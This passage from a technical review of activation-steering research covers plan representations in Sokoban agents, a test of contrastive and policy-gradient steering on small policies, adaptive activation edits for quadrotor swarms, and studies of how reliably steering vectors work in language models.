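| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's move as intended. As in Heist, being able to read something from the activations did not guarantee being able to control it. The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction but was slightly worse for steering.

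Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box edits tended to fail when the new move would have left the box stuck. For the best-case figure, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without stranding the box. But three tries would raise the success rate anyway. If each try were independent, a 49.3% chance of success would rise to 87%, and a 7.1% chance would rise to 20%. Both results are close to those in the table, so the increase doesn't show that the edits failed because the agent avoids getting boxes stuck. The best-case figure also measures whether a move can be changed at all, which is a weaker test than whether it can be changed to a chosen one.

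Agent routes were easier to steer than box routes in the handcrafted levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that box moves were about seven times as easy to change as agent moves in the hard levels. Differences between the tests could explain this. In the handcrafted levels for agent routes, the edited stretch involves only walking. In the hard levels, many of the agent's moves are pushes, which depend largely on the plan for the box. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only the square that the box or agent currently occupied, leaving the rest of the old plan intact, whereas the handcrafted tests suppressed the whole short route. So even within one network design, how steerable a concept appears depends heavily on the levels and on how much of the plan the edit covers.

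### How the network stores, extends and prunes a plan

Later work on the same network showed that the probes had read the plan indirectly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 memory channels and identified 59 "path channels" that hold planned moves. A high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across it.

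To check these labels, the team wiped the path channels' memory of earlier steps while still letting them respond to the current board. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Given a board, the network first places short segments of its planned route next to boxes and targets. Convolutional filters then extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two meet. The filters that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so the route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

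Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The same filters carry these values back along a segment that has run into a wall, which erases it and lets another route develop. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive where a plan was about to fade, which prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones. Where two complete routes compete, the short-range channels for different directions suppress one another until only the most active one remains. When the team removed the connections between the channels for two of these directions, both routes stayed active.

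Editing the path channels directly worked better than using the probes. It changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, while the probes managed at most 82.5% and 20.7%. These scores also count a success when any alternative action works. The team attributes the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the next action. Editing those is close to choosing the agent's action for it, so this result is weak evidence about steering a plan.

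The team found similar path channels and extension filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Their agent trained for two billion steps and Bush and colleagues' agent for only 250 million, but the competition between directions had formed in the team's agent by 19 million steps, so the two agents probably plan in much the same way. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports plans in other recurrent Sokoban agents. At first, probes decoded a more complete plan from a four-layer network than from a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. These results show that plans can be read in more agents, but not that the plans can be changed.

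### Why most edits have to be repeated

Edits usually don't last, even though the network has memory, because it goes on planning after the edit. When Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to dictate a box's direction for four steps in a nearly empty level, the agent followed them, but on the fifth step, after the editing stopped, it switched to a shorter route.

The account of path channels explains why. Every new observation starts segments beside the boxes and targets, and the filters keep extending them. Because the short route is still open, the network will find it again unless something keeps suppressing it. The network also deletes each move from the plan once the agent has made it, so a direction vector is no longer needed after the agent or box has passed. This fits the schedule in the handcrafted levels, where the "never" vectors stayed on throughout and the direction vectors did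 not.

Some single edits do last. In a level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues marked one of them at the first step, and the agent followed it to the end. In the later work, they wrote two partial routes into the starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and selected the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network selected the short one. The network ordinarily selects short routes because they are completed sooner, so writing in part of a long route beforehand can reverse the choice.

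A finished plan also seems hard to change. When Bush and colleagues opened a better route mid-game by removing a wall, the agent only sometimes changed its plan. They suggest the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, the effect of a brief edit should last if the edit completes a route before any competing route is complete, but the edit should need repeating if a better route is still developing.

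### A map of moves rather than a disposition

These vectors transfer well. Vectors from probes trained on ordinary levels worked in handcrafted ones, the same 32 numbers could mark any square on the board, and several vectors could work together in one level. But the researchers had to know what to look for, label it in thousands of recorded games and choose which squares to edit in each new level. The cheese vector needed no labelled squares, although it worked only when the cheese was in a similar place.

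Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, offer some evidence of how much that prior knowledge matters. They gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. The agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average, and were better at reading concepts from the activations than at using them to change the network's behaviour.

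The edits also did not change the agent's goal. In the handcrafted levels, a trial counted as a success only if every box ended up on a target, so only the route changed. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind both Taufeeque papers, has a more ambitious long-term aim. Its post about the Sokoban work, *Pacing Outside the Box*, describes a programme to find and modify the goals or planning procedures inside networks.

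The intervention that came closest to changing the network's behavior in general altered its weights rather than its activations. The original network solves zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15, because its plans fade over long distances. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2, which let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The change affected how far the network could plan in any level, without anyone marking squares, but it didn't change the goal of those plans.

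A similar edit to a language model would change one planned step of an answer, at a position the researcher already knew. A vector meant to make a model more honest would instead have to work across conversations without anyone marking where honesty matters.

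## Language-model steering methods tried on small policies

The Sokoban edits depended on thousands of labelled games, while the standard methods for language models need only two sets of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. If small policies and language models are steerable for the same reasons, those methods should work on a small policy too. In July 2026 Poupart and colleagues tried three of them on a policy with a single choice to make.

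The first method was Contrastive Activation Addition. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reported that it shifted multiple-choice answers on all seven behaviours tested, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The second, K-Steer, comes from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*. It trains a small nonlinear classifier *g* to recognise behaviours from activations, then moves the current activations in the direction that most improves the classifier's score for the desired behaviour:

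h′ = h − α ∇_h L(g(h))

The loss L is low when the classifier detects the desired behaviour. K-Steer computes the gradient separately for each input, so the edit changes with the input. K-Steer beat contrastive addition at producing chosen tones and debating styles in three language models.

The third is *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a language-model technique to robot policies. It raised the policies' success rates. COAST rescales activations instead of adding a vector to them. It finds the directions in which activations vary most during successful attempts, discounts those that also vary during failures, and shrinks activations in all other directions.

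### A choice between two routes

The policy moves across a three-by-three grid with a wall in the middle. It starts at the middle of the left side, the goal is at the middle of the right side, and the upper and lower routes both take four moves. Its network has two hidden layers of 16 activations each and 484 weights. Training rewarded the policy for reaching the goal by either route.

To make the policy favour the upper route, Poupart and colleagues labelled all activations from successful upper-route runs as positive and all those from successful lower-route runs as negative. They chose each method's coefficient using separate validation runs. They also tested ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and their own method, Policy Gradient Steering.

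| Method | Upper route, when steering up | Lower route, when steering down | Average moves, when steering up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 | 4.34 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

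None of the three borrowed methods clearly beat a random vector. COAST brought the policy's choice of route close to an even split, whichever route it was meant to favour. Policy Gradient Steering edited both hidden layers, while the borrowed methods edited only the second. But it still reached 0.81 when Poupart and colleagues restricted it to the second layer, so the extra layer doesn't explain why it did better than the borrowed methods.

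More data would not have made the contrastive methods work either. With just one demonstration of each route, Policy Gradient Steering again reached 0.82, while contrastive addition reached 0.40.

### Why the contrast is zero at the fork

The policy has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation. Both routes begin from the same square, with the same observation o₀. At the moment of choice, the contrast is therefore

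h(o₀) − h(o₀) = 0

The vector that Poupart and colleagues tested isn't zero, because it averages over whole runs. For one four-move demonstration of each route, it is

v = ¼ [(h_start − h_start) + (h_upper left − h_lower left) + (h_upper middle − h_lower middle) + (h_upper right − h_lower right)]

The first bracket is zero, and the others compare squares the policy reaches only after it has chosen a direction. The vector therefore describes where the policy went and contains no information about the activations that led it to turn one way or the other.

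The vector may even point slightly the wrong way. Adding it at the start makes the activations more like those on the upper squares, but the policy doesn't move up from any of those squares. It leaves the first two by moving right and the upper-right one by moving down, with probability 0.93. On the lower-right square it moves up, with probability 0.88. So the part of the vector most related to vertical movement links "upper" with moving down. That would fit the small drops in the table, from 0.43 to 0.41 and from 0.57 to 0.52, though both are well within the variation between runs.

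K-Steer has the same difficulty, because its classifier receives identical start-square activations with both labels and so can't learn which action to favour there. The classifier can learn to tell upper squares from lower ones, and its gradient then pushes the start square's activations toward those of upper squares.

### How the policy gradient separates the two actions

Policy Gradient Steering averages (G_t − b(o_t)) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t), the gradient of each action's log-probability with respect to h, weighted by how much better than expected the action turned out. If the runs come from another policy μ, each term is also multiplied by π(a_t | o_t) / μ(a_t | o_t), which gives more weight to actions that the steered policy is more likely to take than μ is.

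The important difference from a contrast is that the gradient depends on the action as well as the observation. In this network the second hidden layer feeds straight into the action scores. Each action *a* has its own list of weights w_a, its score is w_a·h plus a constant, and the network converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way (by exponentiating them and dividing by the total). The gradient is then

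∇_h log π(a | o) = w_a − w̄, where w̄ = Σ_b π(b | o) w_b

Give the upper route a return of +1, the lower route −1, and set the baseline to zero. Up to a scaling factor, the two demonstrations together contribute at the fork

(+1)(w_up − w̄) + (−1)(w_down − w̄) = w_up − w_down

The activations h and w̄ are the same in both demonstrations, so w̄ cancels. This leaves exactly the direction that raises the score for "up" relative to "down".

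Later moves also enter the average, and some of them oppose the push at the fork. The upper route ends with a move down, which is credited, and the lower route ends with a move up, which is penalized. But the gradient is small for an action the policy was already almost certain to take, because w̄ is then nearly equal to w_a. The later moves cancel only about a fifth of the push at the fork, given the action probabilities that Poupart and colleagues publish and equal credit for every move.

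However, the vector is the same on every square, so it also pushes the policy upwards where going up doesn't help. On the upper-right square, where the policy needs to go down, the probability of trying to go up rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which helps to explain why steered runs take slightly longer.

### Contrasting inputs and contrasting outcomes

Contrastive steering worked on the maze agent because the cheese vector was computed from two different inputs, the same maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse on the same square. The gridworld vector was computed from two outcomes of a single input. If the maze team had compared runs in which the mouse went to the cheese with runs in which it passed the cheese by, all starting from the same decision square of the same maze, the contrast at that square would also have been zero.

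So the gridworld failure reveals less about small policies than it might seem to. It follows from how Poupart and colleagues built the contrast, and it would have happened whether or not small policies and language models represent concepts in similar ways. A more informative test would compare inputs in the gridworld too, for example by subtracting the activations on the upper-right square, where the policy goes down, from those on the lower-right square, where it goes up. If the resulting vector still failed to send the policy up from the start, that would count against the analogy with language models. (Contrasting inputs is no guarantee of success, since contrastive vectors also did badly on the Heist agent.)

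Language-model contrasts can't all be classified cleanly as contrasts of inputs or of the model's own actions. Activation Addition compares two different prompts, much as the cheese vector compares two mazes. Panickssery and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, pair two copies of a question that differ only in the answer, and they record the activations at the answer letter. This is formally a contrast of inputs because the texts differ, but the model would normally produce the answer itself. One token earlier, the two texts are identical and the contrast would be zero, as it is at the fork. In this respect the method is closer to comparing the upper-left square with the lower-left one.

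One likely reason the method works in language models is that their activations at the answer represent more than the answer's letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that, from about a third of the way through the layers, activations separated by whether the answer showed the behaviour, as well as by letter. A sycophantic answer is evidence about what the rest of the text will be like, so representing the sycophancy can help a model predict that text. Representing a preference for upper routes would not help the gridworld policy in a comparable way, because its best next move depends only on the square it is on.

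Longer examples give the model more to represent. *VSPO* (2026) uses a stronger model to rewrite each of a smaller model's answers in two opposite directions, then subtracts one set's average activations from the other's. Both versions answer the same prompt, but their wording differs in many places, so the contrast doesn't depend on a single choice.

A steering vector built from contrasting examples can also capture the next output itself. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used questions about whether some behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built the vector by comparing activations just before the answer in situations that call for different answers, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A stood for expected, B for taboo and C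 for normal. The vector still favoured the old letters by 3.00 on a log-probability scale, while its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33.

Gao and colleagues also computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores, which plays the same role as w_up − w_down in the gridworld. The part of the steering vector along such gradients made up only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on the letters. On this task, then, the contrast worked mainly because it happened to contain the direction a policy gradient would have found. The result isn't general, because on another set of moral judgements the vectors followed the meaning more than the letters.

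The problem at the fork could still arise in language models. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled the continuation from each token of an answer and found evidence in GPT-3.5 of "forking tokens", single tokens whose choice greatly changes the outcome. Suppose someone samples many answers to one prompt, labels them good or bad, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. If two answers are identical up to a forking token, their activations are also identical until the model chooses that token, so a contrast between them can only describe what followed the choice.

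Vectors trained on reward avoid this, and they have done well in language models. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors and matched the mathematics scores of models fully fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that such vectors account for much of the gain from full fine-tuning. Their last-layer vector acted mostly on the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Similarly, in the gridworld, most of the vector's effect came from the first move, and steering nearly matched fine-tuning. Success in language models therefore predicted success in the gridworld well for vectors trained on reward but poorly for contrasts.

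### Three chess tactics at once

Poupart and colleagues next tested whether steering vectors could be combined, using the chess network Maia-1500. They made separate vectors for three tactics: forks, which attack two pieces at once; pins, which hold a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable one; and skewers, which force a valuable piece to move and expose another behind it. For each tactic they used 40 puzzles and gave a reward of 1 for the correct move.

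They set each coefficient so that the vector would change the policy by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the steered and original action probabilities are identical. For small edits the divergence grows with the square of the coefficient, so a target of ε requires

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

The matrix F measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to small changes in the activations. ε was 0.1 for every vector.

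Applied alone, the vectors raised the average log-probability of the correct move by 0.403, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. Applying all three at once raised it by 0.804, a factor of about 2.2. Retention, the gain in combination divided by the gain alone, was 1.53 in the worst case. Two otherwise similar networks, which imitate weaker and stronger players, gave 1.57 and 1.61.

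A retention above 1 means that the vectors reinforce one another, which is different from each keeping its own separate effect. The combined KL divergence suggests how much they overlap. If *c* is the average correlation between the changes that two vectors make to the policy, the same approximation gives

combined KL ≈ 0.1 × (3 + 6c)

Three unrelated vectors would give 0.3, and three that make the same change would give 0.9. Poupart and colleagues measured 0.69, which implies a correlation of about 0.65. The approximation is rough for a change this large, but it suggests that the vectors share much of their effect. Perhaps they all favour the forcing moves that solve most puzzles. Applying the fork vector to pin puzzles would test this. The maze vectors are a better example of independent control, because one removed the attraction to the cheese and the other added an attraction to the corner.

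Fine-tuning also allows this kind of composition. Adding together three separately fine-tuned sets of weight changes gave a retention of 1.58, but required storing 663,552 numbers instead of 1,152. The choice of layer mattered more. Vectors in the earliest of the network's six main blocks had a worst-case retention of 1.53, compared with only 0.45 for those in the last block. Edits to the part that turns the final activations into moves made the average puzzle result worse than no steering.

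### Football teams that respond unevenly

The third setting was a football simulation with four trained team policies. One of them, group_pressure, rarely passes the ball. A vector that rewarded completed passes raised its average from 6.0 to 29.8 passes per match, while random vectors and fine-tuning with the same KL target left it at about 5. The number of passes with the vector varied greatly between matches, with a standard deviation of 16.0. Vectors made from matches against one opponent also increased the average number of passes against the others.

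The results were much weaker when Poupart and colleagues extended the method to all four teams and three behaviours. The table gives averages over five matches before and after steering, and each entry uses a separate vector.

| Team policy | Completed passes | Possession regained | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive_passer | 116.0 → 133.6 | 26.0 → 25.6 | 7.2 → 5.6 |
| flank_pass | 70.2 → 28.2 | 35.6 → 35.0 | 9.4 → 13.4 |
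| group_pressure | 6.0 → 12.0 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 10.6 → 9.4 |
| offensive_passer | 49.2 → 64.4 | 40.8 → 42.6 | 23.6 → 15.2 |

Only five of the 12 averages moved in the intended direction. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between matches, but the largest is not. Steering flank_pass towards passing reduced its passes by more than half.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which action deserves credit. In the gridworld, a single early move determines the route, but a completed pass or a regained ball depends on many moves by several players. The method's discount factor controls how far back it assigns credit. In one series of tests on group_pressure, a factor of 0.25 produced 29.8 completed passes, while factors of 0 and 1 produced 8.8 and 7.2. The unsteered team completed 7.4. The gridworld result alone would have suggested a much more dependable method.

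The chess and football experiments did not include contrastive addition, so they don't show whether it also fails in larger policies. It might do better in chess, where the puzzles start from different positions and a contrast could compare inputs.

### Edits that change with the situation

A fixed vector applies the same push everywhere. This caused a slight problem in the upper-right square of the gridworld, but it can be disastrous for a group of flying robots. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) worked with a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors around obstacles to their goals. They wanted the robots to follow set speeds, fly in square formations, or avoid surveillance cameras, without changing the policy's weights.

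They first trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of 30 activations and selected the features most closely correlated with the behaviour they wanted. A second, smaller network then edits each selected feature ℓ_j at every time step:

ℓ′_j = m_j ℓ_j + c_j

The second network computes m_j and c_j for each robot from the current situation, including the positions of its teammates. If m_j were fixed at 1 and c_j were constant, this would be ordinary steering in the autoencoder's features. Das and colleagues trained the second network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the new behaviour and penalties for crashes. They tested each method in 1,000 simulated environments.

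| Edit | Speed error (m/s) | Formation error | Formation flights without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed vector | 0.305 | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Adjustment based on a linear probe | 0.294 | 0.315 | 95.8% |
| Changing multiplication only | 0.318 | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Changing addition only | 0.129 | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Changing multiplication and addition | 0.085 | 0.086 | 98.5% |

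The fixed vector made the formation worse than no steering, as expected when a robot must sometimes move left and sometimes right to keep its place. Addition that adapts to the situation fixed most of that problem but caused many collisions. Allowing multiplication as well removed nearly all of the collisions. The full method also worked on real quadrotors without further training.

A steering method can adapt to the situation and still fail. K-Steer did so in the gridworld because its classifier learned from labels on activations and never from the effects of its edits. The probe-based adjustment for the quadrotors had the same limitation. The second network instead learned from what the robots did after each edit, as Policy Gradient Steering learns from what followed each action.

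This also makes the quadrotor result harder to compare with a steering vector. The original policy receives no information about cameras, yet the full method reduced the robots' exposure to them by 68%. The second network must have determined where to fly, using the original policy's ability to fly there. When Das and colleagues trained a similar network to correct the motor commands instead of the activations, with the same reward and amount of training, it reduced the formation error only to 0.247. Changing activations therefore worked better than changing motor commands, but the success depended on a second trained policy that continually selected the changes.

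## Controlled tests of reliability in language models

In most steering of language models, a researcher computes one vector, picks a coefficient and adds the same scaled vector for every input, with no second network to adjust it as the situation changes. The method therefore relies on a single direction having much the same effect across very different inputs. The first demonstrations gave little evidence on whether it does, and later work tested this directly.

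### Love, hate and weddings in GPT-2-XL

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* in August 2023, a few months after the cheese vector. Three of them had also worked on the maze. Their main model was GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 1,600 activations per token in its residual stream. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference at the first few token positions of a new prompt. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it continued with a declaration of love.

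The team made a wedding vector by subtracting the activations for a blank from those for "weddings". They then computed the model's perplexity on each sentence of 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that follows. The vector lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences and left it about the same elsewhere. When the steered model wrote its own text, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector had almost no effect on a general-knowledge test of 29,774 sentences.

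Steering seems to have worked unusually well for weddings. The team made vectors from other single words and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the completions were about the intended topic. The share that were on topic rose by 5 to 20%, except for "art", where it didn't rise. These results aren't directly comparable with the wedding result, since they used a different scoring method and coefficient, but the gap is large.

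Turner and colleagues say openly that they tried different pairs of prompts until some worked, then generated three completions for each demonstration and printed the most compelling one. They had 12 vectors that they thought showed something distinctive, and left one out because its completions were unimpressive. This is good evidence that some vectors work, which is the weakest sense of steerability. They also proposed that the direction for love versus hate stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs, a stronger claim that their demonstrations could hardly test.

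A revised version of the paper adds larger tests, including one in which models had to continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate for turning negative reviews positive from 0.417 to 0.669 in Llama 3 and from 0.445 to 0.564 in OPT, an older model. It also made both models' text less fluent. Because these rates are averages, steering could have helped slightly on every review, or helped a lot on some and hurt on others.

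### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues separated those possibilities by computing the slope of the steering effect for each input. They tested Contrastive Activation Addition in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them written by a language model to probe one trait or opinion. They chose one layer for each model using separate validation data and steered at that layer for every dataset.

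For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. Where steering worked well, the slopes tended to cluster around a single high value. Where it worked badly, they often formed two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero. On several datasets, nearly half the inputs were reversed examples.

Part of the explanation has nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose a vector raises the score of the wanted answer by *b*, and also raises the score of the letter A relative to B by *k*. The total effect is then

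b + k when A is the wanted answer, and b − k when B is.

With b = 0.5 and k = 1, half the inputs move by 1.5 and the other half by −0.5. The average is 0.5, which looks like a modest success. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in their training pairs to keep this kind of bias out of the vector, but they still found it. Steering worked better on one dataset when the wanted answer was B, and on another when it was A. Steering towards "Yes" also generally worked better than steering towards "No". These factors explained a large part of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

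In the maze team's comparable test, the cheese vector had a noticeable reversed effect in only one of 100 mazes. That is far more consistent than anything Tan and colleagues found. But one program generated all the mazes, and the behaviour depended on one visible object. The only results for the top-right vector are plots of individual mazes. The Sokoban and Heist experiments counted successes, which doesn't distinguish edits that had no effect from edits that had the reverse effect.

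### What happens when the prompt changes

Anyone who deploys a steering vector will apply it to prompts that differ from those used to make it. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In two tests, they made the vector from plain prompts and applied it when the user's message contained such an instruction. In two harder tests, they made the vector under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and applied it when the user's message asked for the opposite.

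Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation measures only order, so it would be perfect even if every effect had halved. Average steerability fell when the prompts changed, particularly in Qwen, and for several behaviours the vector failed under ordinary rewording.

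Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between transfer and the difference in behaviour). It is still a drawback, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do, and the vectors transferred less well in those cases.

A maze policy has no prompt, so the closest test to rewording a prompt is changing the maze. Turner tried this with a handful of mazes and found that whether the cheese vector worked depended on the cheese's position. There is no similarly simple rule for which rewordings of a prompt a language-model vector will still work on.

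### Different prompts, different vectors

The examples that produce a vector matter too. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for 36 of the same kind of dataset using seven types of training prompt. A longer master's thesis, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, analyses the same experiments in more detail. The simplest prompt type appends the chosen answer to the question and records the activations there. The others add an instruction, five worked examples or both, with or without the appended answer. (Without either an instruction or examples, dropping the answer would leave two identical texts and a contrast of zero, as at the fork in the gridworld.)

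For each dataset and prompt type, the team computed a steering vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 others in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Every prompt type moved answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. But steering moved answers in the opposite direction for about a third of all test inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The seven vectors for one dataset often pointed in quite different directions. Cosine similarity between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Several of these different vectors had similar average effects, so a dataset doesn't have a single "honesty vector" or "sycophancy vector".

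Steering vectors made from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8. The correlations were much lower across individual questions, and vectors made from five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. Whether steering has the opposite of its intended effect on a question therefore depends on the vector as well as the question. A developer who checks that a vector works on an important input would have to check again after changing how the vector was made.

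### Predicting success from the training activations

Braun asks whether one can predict which datasets will steer well. One measure is how closely the activation differences between wanted and unwanted answers agree in direction. The steering vector *v* is the average of these differences, Δ_i, over the training pairs *i*. It is about as long as a typical Δ_i when the differences point the same way, and shorter when they disagree, because they partly cancel.

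On the most steerable datasets, a typical Δ_i was about twice as long as *v*. On the least steerable, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length *r*, these ratios translate directly into angles:

average cosine between Δ_i and v = ‖v‖ / r

The average cosine is thus about 0.5 for the best datasets and below 0.25 for the worst. The lengths within a dataset vary only moderately. Even in the best datasets, a single pair differs considerably from the average. Higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer reversed examples.

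The other measure is separability. Braun projects the activations onto the line through the average for wanted answers and the average for unwanted ones, and computes

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (standard deviation within each group)

If both groups are normally distributed, about 2% of the unwanted group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and about 31% when d′ is 1. Datasets with a high d′ also steered better.

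These diagnostics are useful because they require no steering, but they are weaker as explanations. Training prompts that included an instruction produced much closer agreement between pairs, so ten examples were usually enough to fix the direction of the vector, yet those vectors steered no better. This is probably because the same instruction appears in every pair and adds the same difference each time. The agreement then reflects the instruction's wording and may reveal little about the behaviour. Agreement seems to predict success when the prompts have the same form, but it would be unwise to use it to choose between forms.

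Braun also reports that, even on datasets where steering worked poorly, two standard classifiers found directions that separated the groups, one completely and the other with little overlap. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and the steering vector misses it, because Braun projected the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, and with more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

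The maze experiments offer only indirect evidence on agreement. The difference that cheese makes to the activations corresponds to Δ_i, and it seems to change little when the mouse moves but a lot when the cheese moves.

### Thirty-six models and three other methods

Tan and colleagues tested two models and found that datasets that were easy to steer in one were usually easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.769. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Experiments on many more models suggest that the choice of model matters more than this result implies.

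*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with the prediction read from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. It doesn't edit activations. DoLa raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 0.26 to 0.32 in the first Llama model, which came from the family DoLa's inventors had used. It gave no useful improvement in most of the other nine models, and in the largest Qwen model accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

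The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A language model shown five English words with their French translations will usually translate a sixth. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the activation from one such prompt, and the researcher overwrites the existing activation with it. Only the function vector is a steering vector in the sense of a vector added with a coefficient.

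Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, in 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples produce.

| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors, best layer |
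|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The results for the best settings are generous because they count only the best score on 50 test words. The search covered eight numbers of attention heads, eight coefficients and every layer, which makes 2,048 combinations in a model with 32 layers. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half of the five-example accuracy.

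The assumption behind function vectors, that a few attention heads carry the task, also failed in places. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. The team compared the models' architectures and found no feature that predicted where the methods would fail. Post-training made function vectors work better on average and task vectors worse.

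These results are compatible with the finding that datasets matter. The datasets can rank similarly in two models even if the models differ in how far any of the datasets steer them, and function vectors also differ from contrastive vectors. But we clearly can't assume that a method that works in one or two models will work in another. Turner checked the cheese vector on 14 sister networks, which was a more careful test of replication than in most early language-model work, though those networks were far more alike than these 36 models.

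### Against prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can work reliably and still be a worse choice than writing an instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the options on 500 concepts in instruction-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The task was to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared (*c*), whether the answer followed the request (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

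score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A vector that makes the model write incoherently about bridges therefore scores 0. For each concept and method, the team chose the coefficient using half the requests and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well most methods could detect the concept in existing text, using the probability that a passage containing the concept scores higher than one that doesn't.

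| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
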